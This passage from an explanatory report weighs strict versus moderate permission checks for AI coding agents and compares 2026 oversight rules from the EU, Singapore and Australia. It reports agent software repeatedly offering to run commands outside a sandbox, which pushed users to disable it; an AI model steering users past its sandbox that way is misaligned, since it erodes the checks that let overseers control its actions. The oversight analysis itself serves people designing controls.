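The main objection to these limits is that people may respond by removing every check. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, either by allowing too much or by blocking legitimate work. In 41 reports, the problem was a sandbox that didn't fit the task. Some sandboxes blocked tests or stopped projects from building, and the agent's software repeatedly offered to run the command outside the sandbox, which pushed users to disable the sandbox.

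The value of a strict check depends on how many users switch it off. Suppose a moderate check leaves each user with 4 units of expected harm and nobody switches it off. A strict check would leave 1 unit, but users who switch it off face 10. The strict check is better on average as long as fewer than a third of users switch it off. If those users tend to have more valuable systems and face 20 units, the strict check is better only if fewer than about 16 percent switch it off.

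The bypass rate can't be used directly in this calculation, because some people would skip the checks however mild they were. Still, the objection clearly applies to prompts for routine commands, which interrupt people constantly and catch little, but it applies less to a ban on leaking secrets, which most users will rarely run into. Staging may reduce the temptation to bypass checks, since YoloFS needed less input from users while protecting more of their files.

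A company can also set limits that employees can't remove, for example by never giving the agent a password that permits deletion. Employees who find this too restrictive might turn to an agent the company doesn't control. A quick way to request temporary access would give them less reason to do so.

### What oversight rules required by late 2026

Rules on human oversight differ in how directly they deal with these problems:

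| Source | Status in December 2026 | Human review | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | People must be able to override and stop the system, and stay aware of over-reliance | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of reviewers | Restricted access and gradual rollout |
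| Guidance from Australia and partners | Guidance | Approval where errors are costly | Strict privileges, starting with low-risk tasks |

Under Article 14, a system with more autonomy should have stronger oversight, but risk compensation can lead operators to weaken it. The article doesn't specify how many dangerous actions reviewers must catch, and it doesn't generally require them to approve each action. It does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, with exceptions for areas such as policing. A second reviewer may add less than expected. If two people each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25 percent, and fewer if each relies on the other.

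Article 14 did not yet apply to any operator at the end of 2026. Citing delays in preparing technical standards, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether widening an older system's permissions would count as a design change. Many coding and email agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

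The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, deals more directly with inattentive reviewers. It recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within a second is probably not reading. But a low override rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good, and planted prompts could help a firm tell which.

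The May guidance from ASD (2026) and its partners recommends deploying agents incrementally. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for human approval of actions such as system resets and deletion of critical records, and prioritizes reversibility over efficiency. CyberScoop reports that it also says system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Under that rule, a more careful agent can't reduce its own supervision, though the designers still can.

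On 11 August, three days before auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users, ASD advised individuals to keep a person reviewing and approving agents' actions. If those reviewers do no better than Anthropic's testers, they will catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode would. But ASD also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which limits the damage from the commands reviewers miss.
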